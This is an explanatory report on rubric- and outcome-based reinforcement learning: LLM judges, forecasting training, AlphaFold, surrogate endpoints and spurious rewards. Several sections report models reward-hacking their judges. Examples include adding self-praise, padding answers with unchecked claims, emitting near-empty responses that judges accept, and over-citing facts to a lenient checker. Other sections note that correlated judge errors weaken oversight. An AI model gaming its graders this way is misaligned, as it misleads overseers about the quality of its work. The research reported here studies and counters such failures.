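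The fields also differ in training. When Motwani and colleagues scored each answer separately instead of comparing answers in pairs, the gain on HealthBench fell only from 14.6% to 13.4%. In fiction, the same change cut the win rate from 73.9% to 55.7%, not far above the 50% that would mean no improvement. They attribute this difference to the criteria. A judge can check whether a medical answer lists a treatment's side effects, but whether a story has a clear plot is more a matter of opinion. Developers could build a rubric for both fields, but the one for fiction gave a much weaker reward, and paying for more criteria wouldn't obviously fix that.

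## Do gains from model-graded rewards survive a different judge?

In many rubric experiments, the same model judges answers during training and in the final test. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o mini for both on HealthBench. A score can rise because the answers improved or because the trained model learned what that judge overrates. Regrading the answers with a different judge helps separate these two causes.

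### How a score can rise while quality falls

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Random errors in a judge's scores average out over many attempts, but a model can learn to produce the features that a biased judge favors. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the judge adds 0.5 whenever an answer praises itself. An answer of quality 0.7 without praise scores 0.7, while one of quality 0.5 with praise scores 1.0. If both are in the same group, GRPO makes the worse one more likely.

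Early in training, few attempts contain any praise, so most differences in score reflect quality, and score and quality rise together. Later, it becomes easier to gain half a point by adding praise than by improving the answer. A fixed bonus stops affecting training once every attempt earns it, because GRPO only compares attempts within a group. A preference for longer answers can keep affecting training because answers can keep getting longer.

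Wang and colleagues set up this situation on purpose by adding 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. In six of eight training runs, the total kept climbing after the ordinary score had stalled or started to fall. In the other two, the model never picked up the rewarded feature. Training on health questions raised a small Qwen model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise.

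The general idea is known as Goodhart's law, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* traces its main elements to work from 1969 and 1975. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* defines over-optimisation as the stage where raising the proxy reward lowers the true one, as happened in the 2022 experiment with a "gold" reward model.

### One judge for training, three for testing

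*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, tests for this with ordinary rubrics and no planted bias. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so any difference in score came from the judges. The panel isn't fully independent, since OpenAI made GPT-5.4 and both training judges.

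Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the last check. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's medical answers | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| The same for science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New medical credits that the whole panel rejected | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
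| The same for science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in the medical run, all three panel members would have rejected about 65 of every 100 equally weighted criteria that the weak judge newly accepted. On the untrained model's answers, wrong acceptances made up only 10.3% of that judge's medical verdicts. The 65% and 10.3% figures have different denominators, but that does not affect the rise from 39% to 65%. Training steered the model towards answers the judge wrongly accepted, so a test on a fixed set of answers can make a judge look safer than it will be in use.

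Still, much of the improvement was real. When the weak judge was used for training, the panel's score for the medical answers rose from 24.6% to a peak of 37.9%, then fell only to 36.0%. HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, followed a similar pattern. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and kept nearly all of its gain. The weak judge's score never stopped rising, so a developer watching only that score would have kept training.

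Mahmoud and colleagues used other models to sort 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria by type of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For the sodium bicarbonate question, this would mean giving full credit for the right dose when the criterion also asks for the reason. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had not stated. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a loosely related statement in place of the required one. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, split among the three types in nearly the same proportions.

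### When the rubric is the problem

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, the same three judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

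| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to things it should avoid, such as errors. If a model adds ten claims and four match the rubric, it gets credit for those four, and a false claim among the other six usually won't lower its score. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

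The second comparison reversed the result, but its design partly favored shorter answers. The judges' instructions named conciseness as a quality and placed a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness counted false claims, so an answer nearly three times as long could score lower even if the same share of its claims were false. No doctors compared the two sets of answers. Still, a patient who reads more false claims is worse off, and the loss of conciseness is too large for the wording of the instructions to explain.

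With the strong judge, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science, as scored by one panel member. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding more criteria for specific errors, but they did not test this.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried a cheaper remedy. At each training step they left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, using the same selection for every attempt at a question. A trick that satisfies one criterion then doesn't raise the reward every time. They trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge and tested with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. When training used all the criteria, the score Sonnet gave on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%. When half were left out, it fell 16.4 points, to about 53%.

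Some gains survive a change of judge. Bansal and colleagues had two models from different families rate their search agent's final answers without seeing the training rubric, and the improvement remained. Part of the agent's reward came from an automatic check against known answers, which probably helped. Human annotators who had played no part in training Motwani and colleagues' fiction model also preferred it.

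### Judges that accepted empty answers

Some judges in 2025 had much cruder weaknesses. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one when a training run collapsed. Their model had stopped solving problems and was producing a few words with no content, which the judge marked as correct even though it had the reference answer. They then tried ten such responses on a range of judges. GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time on average, and one large open model accepted them 80.6% of the time. Larger models were not necessarily harder to fool, since the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted 66.8% and the 7-billion-parameter version only 12.6%.

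Zhao and colleagues used a fairly simple fix. They cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentence, labelled them as wrong, and added them to the 160,000 examples used to train new judges. These judges accepted under 1% of the empty responses on average, and the smaller one matched GPT-4o in agreement with human graders. This kind of training works best against weaknesses that somebody has already noticed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the models had learned to produce on their own.

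### Leaving the judge less to decide

Yu and colleagues, at Huawei, reduced the judge's role instead. Their tasks are questions about images, such as reading a chart, and each has its own rubric. If a criterion has an exact answer, a language model only extracts the value from the response, and an ordinary program compares it with the target. The extracting model isn't given the target, so it can't copy it. A model judge decides the remaining criteria using a written reference. It isn't given the image, because it might then work out the answer itself and give credit for something that isn't in the response.

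Failing a single essential criterion also brings the whole reward to zero, much like FrontierCode's blockers, so good details can't make up for a serious mistake. Yu and colleagues trained the grading model itself by reinforcement learning on the combined verdicts of several leading models, which raised its accuracy on individual criteria from 71.7% to 95.0%.

Yu and colleagues compared the method with plain RLVR on three sets of training questions. The starting model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks. RLVR raised this to between 76.4 and 77.4, and the new method to between 77.7 and 78.2. They picked the best checkpoint for each method using the same benchmarks, so both methods' scores are probably a little high. Most of the tests have definite answers, which makes the gains more convincing than a judge's preferences would be, but they provide little evidence about essay writing.

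Yu and colleagues also wrote responses designed to deceive the grader, which wrongly gave credit for 18.0% of the criteria on them. The error rate was modestly higher when a model replaced the comparison program (21.2%) and when the extracting model could see the target (22.4%).

### Models game exact verifiers too

Perhaps model judges are only somewhat worse than the verifiers in mathematics and code. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found many in exact programs, including faulty unit tests and a logic benchmark whose checker tested only the predicted labels. Models trained with that checker learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the rule behind them.

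They conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than how often they occur. Random errors only shrink the average difference in reward between correct and wrong attempts. If a verifier accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share r of correct ones, that difference is

J = 1 − a − r

With a = 0.1 and r = 0.2, J is 0.7, so learning should be slower than with a perfect verifier. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%, so the formula does not guarantee that training will work.

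Errors that a model can trigger do much more damage. In another experiment, the checker for some arithmetic tasks also accepted any answer containing a particular word. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

A model judge can be a better choice than a program that measures the wrong thing. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. There were 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to work out exactly which facts mattered in each and score the explanations accordingly. Training on this exact score raised it from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. When the reward instead came from a simpler program that checked only whether the cited facts were enough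 to settle the decision, the model learned to cite about eight facts where three would do. Its reward reached 0.940, but its exact score fell to 0.667. Using a language model as the judge did no harm, because it ranked the explanations in roughly the right order. The task was narrow and training lasted only 150 steps, but the result is good evidence that a verifier isn't safe just because it is a program.

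Rule-based checkers make mistakes too, but their mistakes tend to do less harm in training than those of model judges. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers in mathematics mostly fail by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. On one set of problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A wrongly rejected answer mostly slows learning, whereas a wrongly accepted one gives the model something to exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports more reward hacking with model judges even within mathematics, so the subject alone doesn't protect a model from a bad verifier. Programmers can also read a faulty test and fix it, but nobody can list in advance everything a model judge will overrate.

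### Will better judges be enough?

Judges have improved a great deal since GPT-4o mini, and the Scale AI results suggest that replacing a weak judge removes most of the errors another model can detect. The largest judge isn't always the best, because what matters is how reliably it applies the rubric. *QUBRIC* reports that a judge with 32 billion parameters did about as well in training as a leading commercial model, which tended to reward longer answers.

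But the models in training improve too, and their mistakes become harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a result in which a judge without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. If the judge and the trained model learned the same false medical claim from similar text, the model will repeat it and the judge will accept it, even if training hasn't taught the model to exploit the judge.

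A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. A simple formula gives the number of independent judges that a panel of k is worth, if φ is the average correlation between their errors:

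effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges, which made them equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), errors were about as correlated between leading judges from different companies (0.42) as between two Gemini models (0.40), and six leading judges were worth only 1.88 independent votes. Adding five weaker open models raised that to 3.83, although a more independent panel did not always give the most accurate majority vote. The panel in the Scale AI study probably has the same limitation, so its figures don't count mistakes that all three members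 share with the training judge.

Judges' favouritism towards their own model family seems to be a smaller concern. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Claude and GPT models judged whether AI agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks, and neither was clearly more lenient towards its own family. Some of the judges' apparent blind spots may also come from faults in the rubric or the human labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two different kinds of judge disagreed with human raters in the same places, and lists unwritten conventions among the possible reasons.

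If better judges keep reducing reward hacking, the investment explanation gains support, because developers can pay for stronger judges and for rubrics that penalise errors. The evidence so far on medical and science questions fits this, since cheap judges and lopsided rubrics account for much of the measured damage. If model judges mostly share the remaining errors, adding another one helps little, and developers have to buy evidence from outside the models. The investment explanation would then hold only where such evidence is affordable. Lean can often verify a mathematical claim in seconds, but testing a drug dose requires a trial on patients.

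## What can be trained when the right answer arrives late?

A drug trial eventually shows whether a dose was right, and an election shows whether a forecast was any good. Experts don't need to agree on what counts as correct in tasks like these, because the outcome determines it, but the difficulty is having to wait for that outcome.

How much the wait matters depends on how many rounds of feedback the training needs. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, and at each step the model wrote new attempts after learning from the previous ones. Counting only the time spent waiting for checks, that many rounds would take:

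| Time per check | Rounds in a year | Time for 10,400 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 31.5 million | 3 hours |
| One day | 365 | 28 years |
| One week | 52 | 200 years |
| Five years | 0.2 | 52,000 years |

A check that takes one second is rarely the bottleneck, because a model usually takes longer than that to write its attempts. If the check takes five years, a developer who started now would not finish the first round until late 2031. Wei says progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because digital iteration is faster.

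Developers can partly make up for late answers by running more tests in each round. A laboratory with enough equipment can test thousands of mixtures side by side. But if the results suggest a better mixture, testing it takes another round, so extra money can usually increase the size of rounds more easily than their number.

### Training on questions that have already resolved

Developers can train a forecasting model without waiting by using old questions whose answers they know but the model doesn't. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, collected news headlines from before that date, and had a 14-billion-parameter model give a probability. A larger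 run used about 100,000 questions, most generated automatically.

The reward was

R = −(p − y)²

where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 80%, the forecast of 80% earns −0.16 on average, while a forecast of 100% earns −0.20, so the model does best by giving the true probability. The average of (p − y)² over many questions is the Brier score. Lower is better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%.

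A single outcome is a noisy measure of a forecast's quality, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a model based on a single outcome can also teach it to write reasoning that merely fits what happened.

The standard GRPO formula made this worse. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model forecasts 90% in one attempt and 100% in another. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.01 and 0, so the overconfident forecast does slightly better. If it doesn't, they are −0.81 and −1, and the overconfident forecast does much worse. The 90% forecast therefore earns the higher reward on average. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference in reward into advantages of +1 and −1. The overconfident forecast then gets +1 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise,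 so training pushes the model towards certainty.

This is roughly what Turtel and colleagues saw. With the standard formula, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When they removed the division, the share fell to 7.9%, but some answers became gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so they had to add penalties for both. They also showed the model each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass it could reproduce memorized outcomes.

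Their best version used a related algorithm, ReMax, and combined seven forecasts per question. On 1,265 later questions, it did better than OpenAI's o1 but worse than the market:

| | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happened. Training closed about 40% of the gap in Brier score between the starting model and the market. In a simulation, small bets based on the trained model's forecasts cost $433 and made a $52 profit, almost all of it on questions where market prices implied an uncertain outcome. Real bets of substantial size would have moved the prices.

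Polymarket's questions were useful for training because people had written them with exact rules for deciding the outcome. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) instead generated questions from news articles and used a separate model with access to later news to determine the outcomes. This model never saw the forecasts, so the forecaster couldn't earn credit by writing persuasively, but the forecaster could still learn any consistent bias in how the model settled questions.

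They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions, in 160 updates of 32 questions each. On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. A model seven times its size, without this training, scored 0.211. The starting model had plenty of room to improve, since it was barely better than a forecast of 50% on every question, which scores 0.25. If they had waited two weeks for outcomes before each update, the training would have taken about six years.

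### How hindsight leaks in

Old questions are a fair test only if the model has no access to the answers. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model with a search tool may retrieve a report written after the event, and that a newer model may have read about the event in training.

Search engines let users restrict results to pages from before a given date, but the filters don't work well. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, used these filters to search for evidence on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. A language model judged which pages gave away answers, though its labels matched human ones fairly well.

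One question from 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database that dated from 2017 but included launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with nothing recent in its text, but a link beside the article led to a story about a launch in December 2023. Omissions can also be informative. A reader who sees that a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 without mentioning a war can infer that there probably wasn't one.

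El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaks helped, using 93 questions for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. A model's Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked the most. A developer who didn't know about the leaks might have mistaken the lower score for excellent forecasting. In training, the same leaks would reward the model for finding the answer instead of predicting it.

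The choice of questions can leak information too. Suppose a question asks whether a minister will resign before 2030. If it has already resolved in 2026, the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2030. To prevent this, Turtel and colleagues tested only on questions originally due to close by the time they built the test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that claims of human-level forecasting based on past questions are hard to trust because information can leak in many ways.

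A frozen archive solves the search problem. Ye and colleagues let models read only Reddit posts from before the chosen date. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues used stored news articles both to write questions and to supply evidence. Their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models, and its improved calibration carried over to tests unrelated to forecasting.

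The other solution is to ask about things that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this every day. At eight in the evening, the system takes about 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model searches the web and gives its probabilities, and the system stores everything the model did. At half past eight the following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds. But the method can fit 365 rounds into a year only because it asks about the next day, and this training may teach a model little about predicting events a year away, such as wars.

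### AI and human forecasters in late 2026

Live tournaments also avoid the leakage problem. Metaculus has run several in which a team of ten professional forecasters faces a team of the ten best AI bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they scored −0.26 in the summer 2026 tournament, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

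The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, on this other test, several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts). The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems have kept improving while the human baseline has not changed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also lists the baseline's age as a limitation.

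Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and entrants are told the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that no entrant, including the superforecasters, has reliably beaten that price, after allowing for the number of entrants tested. The price is therefore a demanding standard, but a system could also score well just by copying it.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. It seems weaker on conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. AI progress is an odd exception, because top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. Alexander cites, for example, a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

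It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from training on outcomes. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, combines news searches with general-purpose models, according to its maker's description in Metaculus's analysis. Alexander puts general-purpose models only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. AI companies may have trained the general-purpose models on resolved questions, but better general reasoning and faster research are at least as plausible an explanation for the improvement. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, stresses that an AI can do a week of human research in half an hour.

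### Fifty years of protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply. Finding the shape by experiment often took months or years of work with X-rays, and sometimes failed.

Crystallographers set up the Protein Data Bank in 1971 as a public archive with seven structures. Journals later required researchers to deposit new structures before publishing. By the time Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, the archive held about 170,000 structures, according to Kourabi and Patel. The archive's American branch has estimated that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average, at least fifty times the usual price of a training task for a language model. Replacing all 170,000 would cost about $17 billion. Governments and charities paid for most of the work, and biologists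 wanted the structures for their own research.

AlphaFold learned from known protein structures rather than by trial and error. Its training software compared predicted atom positions with those in the archive and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. AlphaFold also used public databases of protein sequences, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. Determining each structure had required a slow experiment, but once the structure was in the archive, a program could compare predictions with it almost instantly and as often as needed.

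Researchers also needed a way to test whether such programs could predict new structures. A contest called CASP has done this every two years since 1994. Its organisers ask laboratories for the sequences of proteins whose structures they have found, or are about to find, but have not published. As in a live forecasting tournament, teams submit their predictions before the answers are public. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. The main score runs from 0 to 100, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable to an experiment. In 2020 AlphaFold's second version had a median score of 92.4.

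This is a good case for the investment explanation, since people built a large answer key for what had been a slow experimental field, structural biology. The subject also helped, because a structure found correctly in 1995 is still correct, and the answers share one format and bear on a single question, how a sequence determines a shape. An equally expensive archive of business decisions would have neither advantage. The results of a 1995 advertising campaign, for example, are little help in predicting what would work today.

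### GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory

AlphaFold learned from experiments that people had already done. A model can also choose the next experiment. Kourabi and Patel describe how OpenAI had GPT-5 propose changes to a laboratory protocol, read the results and try again. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs automated laboratories, reported a much larger project of this kind.

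The task was to lower the cost of making protein without living cells. Researchers extract the protein-making machinery from cells and mix it in a small well with DNA, salts and an energy source. The yield depends on the mixture, and there are too many possible mixtures to test them all. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. The test protein glows, so an instrument could estimate the yield from the brightness.

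Over six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures. OpenAI says that once GPT-5 had access to a computer, the web and relevant papers, it needed three rounds over two months, or about three weeks a round, to set a new record for low cost. The cost of producing the protein was 40% below the previous best.

The project ran only six rounds, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, but each round tested about 6,000 mixtures, and GPT-5 started with extensive knowledge of chemistry. It learned from results supplied as input, without any change to its weights. The project therefore shows that a capable model can make good use of a few slow rounds, but not that developers can train a model that way. It also covered only one protein and one type of reaction, and staff still had to supply the robots with chemicals.

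Periodic Labs is trying to train models directly on laboratory results. According to Kourabi and Patel, its models are meant to test ideas in increasingly accurate simulators before using the company's own laboratory. Published papers often disagree, while a company that runs its own experiments knows exactly what went into each one and can record the failures too. Kourabi and Patel also suggest using a rubric to reward a model for individual steps. The model would get feedback before the final result arrives, but the method would have all the weaknesses of rubrics.

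### Early signs that mislead

Doctors face the same delay in drug trials, and often measure a surrogate endpoint, which changes sooner than the outcome they care about. For HIV, the amount of virus in the blood is a good surrogate. It responds to treatment within weeks, and earlier trials established that patients with less virus stay healthy for longer.

Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack once looked like a good surrogate too. Patients who had them were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the irregular beats. Doctors were already prescribing both drugs when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing whether they saved lives. The trial enrolled only patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking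 a placebo.

These drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, so a model rewarded for that would have learned to recommend them. Only counting deaths could have revealed the mistake, however much data on heartbeats the model had.

Businesses have similar problems, though usually with less at stake. Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described in 2012 how a bug made Bing show users very poor results. Searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Someone judging by a week of revenue would have kept the bug, because the damage would have appeared later, as users gave up on Bing.

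Validating a proxy therefore takes much more work than using it. Researchers could trust the measurement of HIV because other patients had already been followed for long enough to see who fell ill. A company that wants a quick proxy for customer loyalty needs the same kind of record. Even then, a model may find a way to raise the proxy without increasing loyalty that never occurred in the old data.

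### Which delays can money shorten?

Slow manual work is the easiest delay to shorten. If a technician needs a week to prepare a set of samples, robots may do it in a day. Automation can't help much when the cells take a week to grow.

Money also shortens the wait when researchers need a certain number of events, because it pays for more participants. In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people to test their COVID-19 vaccine. In less than four months, 170 of them fell ill, 8 in the vaccinated group and 162 in the placebo group. With a tenth as many participants, reaching the same number of cases would have taken far longer. But even a larger trial could not have shown in 2020 whether the vaccine would still work in 2022.

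Training on past outcomes avoids even that kind of delay, but it works less well for modern language models than it did for AlphaFold. The events have to be more recent than the base model's training text, which may otherwise include the outcomes. A model whose training text ends in 2025 can practise on thousands of questions about 2026, but the outcome of a five-year question won't be known until 2030. A developer could train a new base model on older text only, but this would come at considerable cost, and the model would have no information about the past five years.

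Simulators can play out years of events in minutes. Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to test AI forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times, which nobody can do with a real election. In principle, developers could use the same outcomes as rewards. But Freeciv runs on rules that people wrote, and nobody has a complete set of rules for a human body or an economy. A simulated patient responds to a drug only in the ways its programmers already know about, so it would probably not have exposed the danger of encainide.

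When a treatment's benefits take five years to appear, the delay comes from the domain itself, as the intrinsic explanation holds. Developers can still start collecting outcomes now, but the results would be useful to models in the 2030s, which may not be reason enough for a company competing over the next few months. An archive can be useful for other purposes before then. The Protein Data Bank was started in 1971 for biologists, who used it for decades before AlphaFold was trained on it.

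## What besides checkable rewards could explain the lead of mathematics and code?

AlphaFold needed 170,000 known structures as well as a way to score its predictions. Mathematics and code also came with a large supply of data. Long before anyone trained a language model on rewards, people had put textbooks, solved exercises, programs and discussions of bugs on the web, and base models learned from them. Some of the progress that people credit to verifiers may be due to what base models had already learned from this data.

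### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much the reward itself matters. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had built for mathematics, with several kinds of reward, some of them deliberately useless. The untrained model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. After 300 steps, its score had risen by these amounts:

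| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss therefore produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. But Llama models (from Meta) and OLMo models (from the Allen Institute for AI) mostly stayed flat or got worse with the useless rewards. The two OLMo models improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers.

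Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to a behavior Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned in pretraining. The model often answered by writing a short Python program and predicting its output, since it couldn't run the program. This worked surprisingly often. The last column below shows the results when the researchers made each model begin its answer by stating that it would use Python.

| Model before training | Answers with Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without | Change when made to use Python |
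|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | −21.6 |

Training with rewards set by coin toss raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of Python to 95.6%. Shao and colleagues think GRPO's limit on each update caused this. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.80 can rise to 0.96, while one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Over many random updates, this favours whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed the limit, random rewards no longer helped reliably.

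With correct rewards, unlike random ones, the model's use of Python rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. This suggests it was probably learning something it could not have learned from random rewards.

### Had the models seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen had learned the test problems from the web. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The rates for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero.

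They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's arithmetic. Shao and colleagues had seen a hint of this when random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME. On the 2025 AIME, which postdates the models' training data, the useless and weak rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

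Some of the apparent gains may have come from underestimating the starting models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting models' scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models, and found that they differed. A base model can lose marks if it hasn't been told how to present its answers. Training can then raise its score by correcting the presentation, even if its mathematics hasn't improved.

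Memorised problems probably don't fully explain why random rewards can improve results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well, and argue that the limit on updates is too weak to explain them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results depended sharply on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, so the prompt alone may bring out useful behaviour that random updates then reinforce. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause still open, but warn that a test older than the model can make almost any reward look useful.

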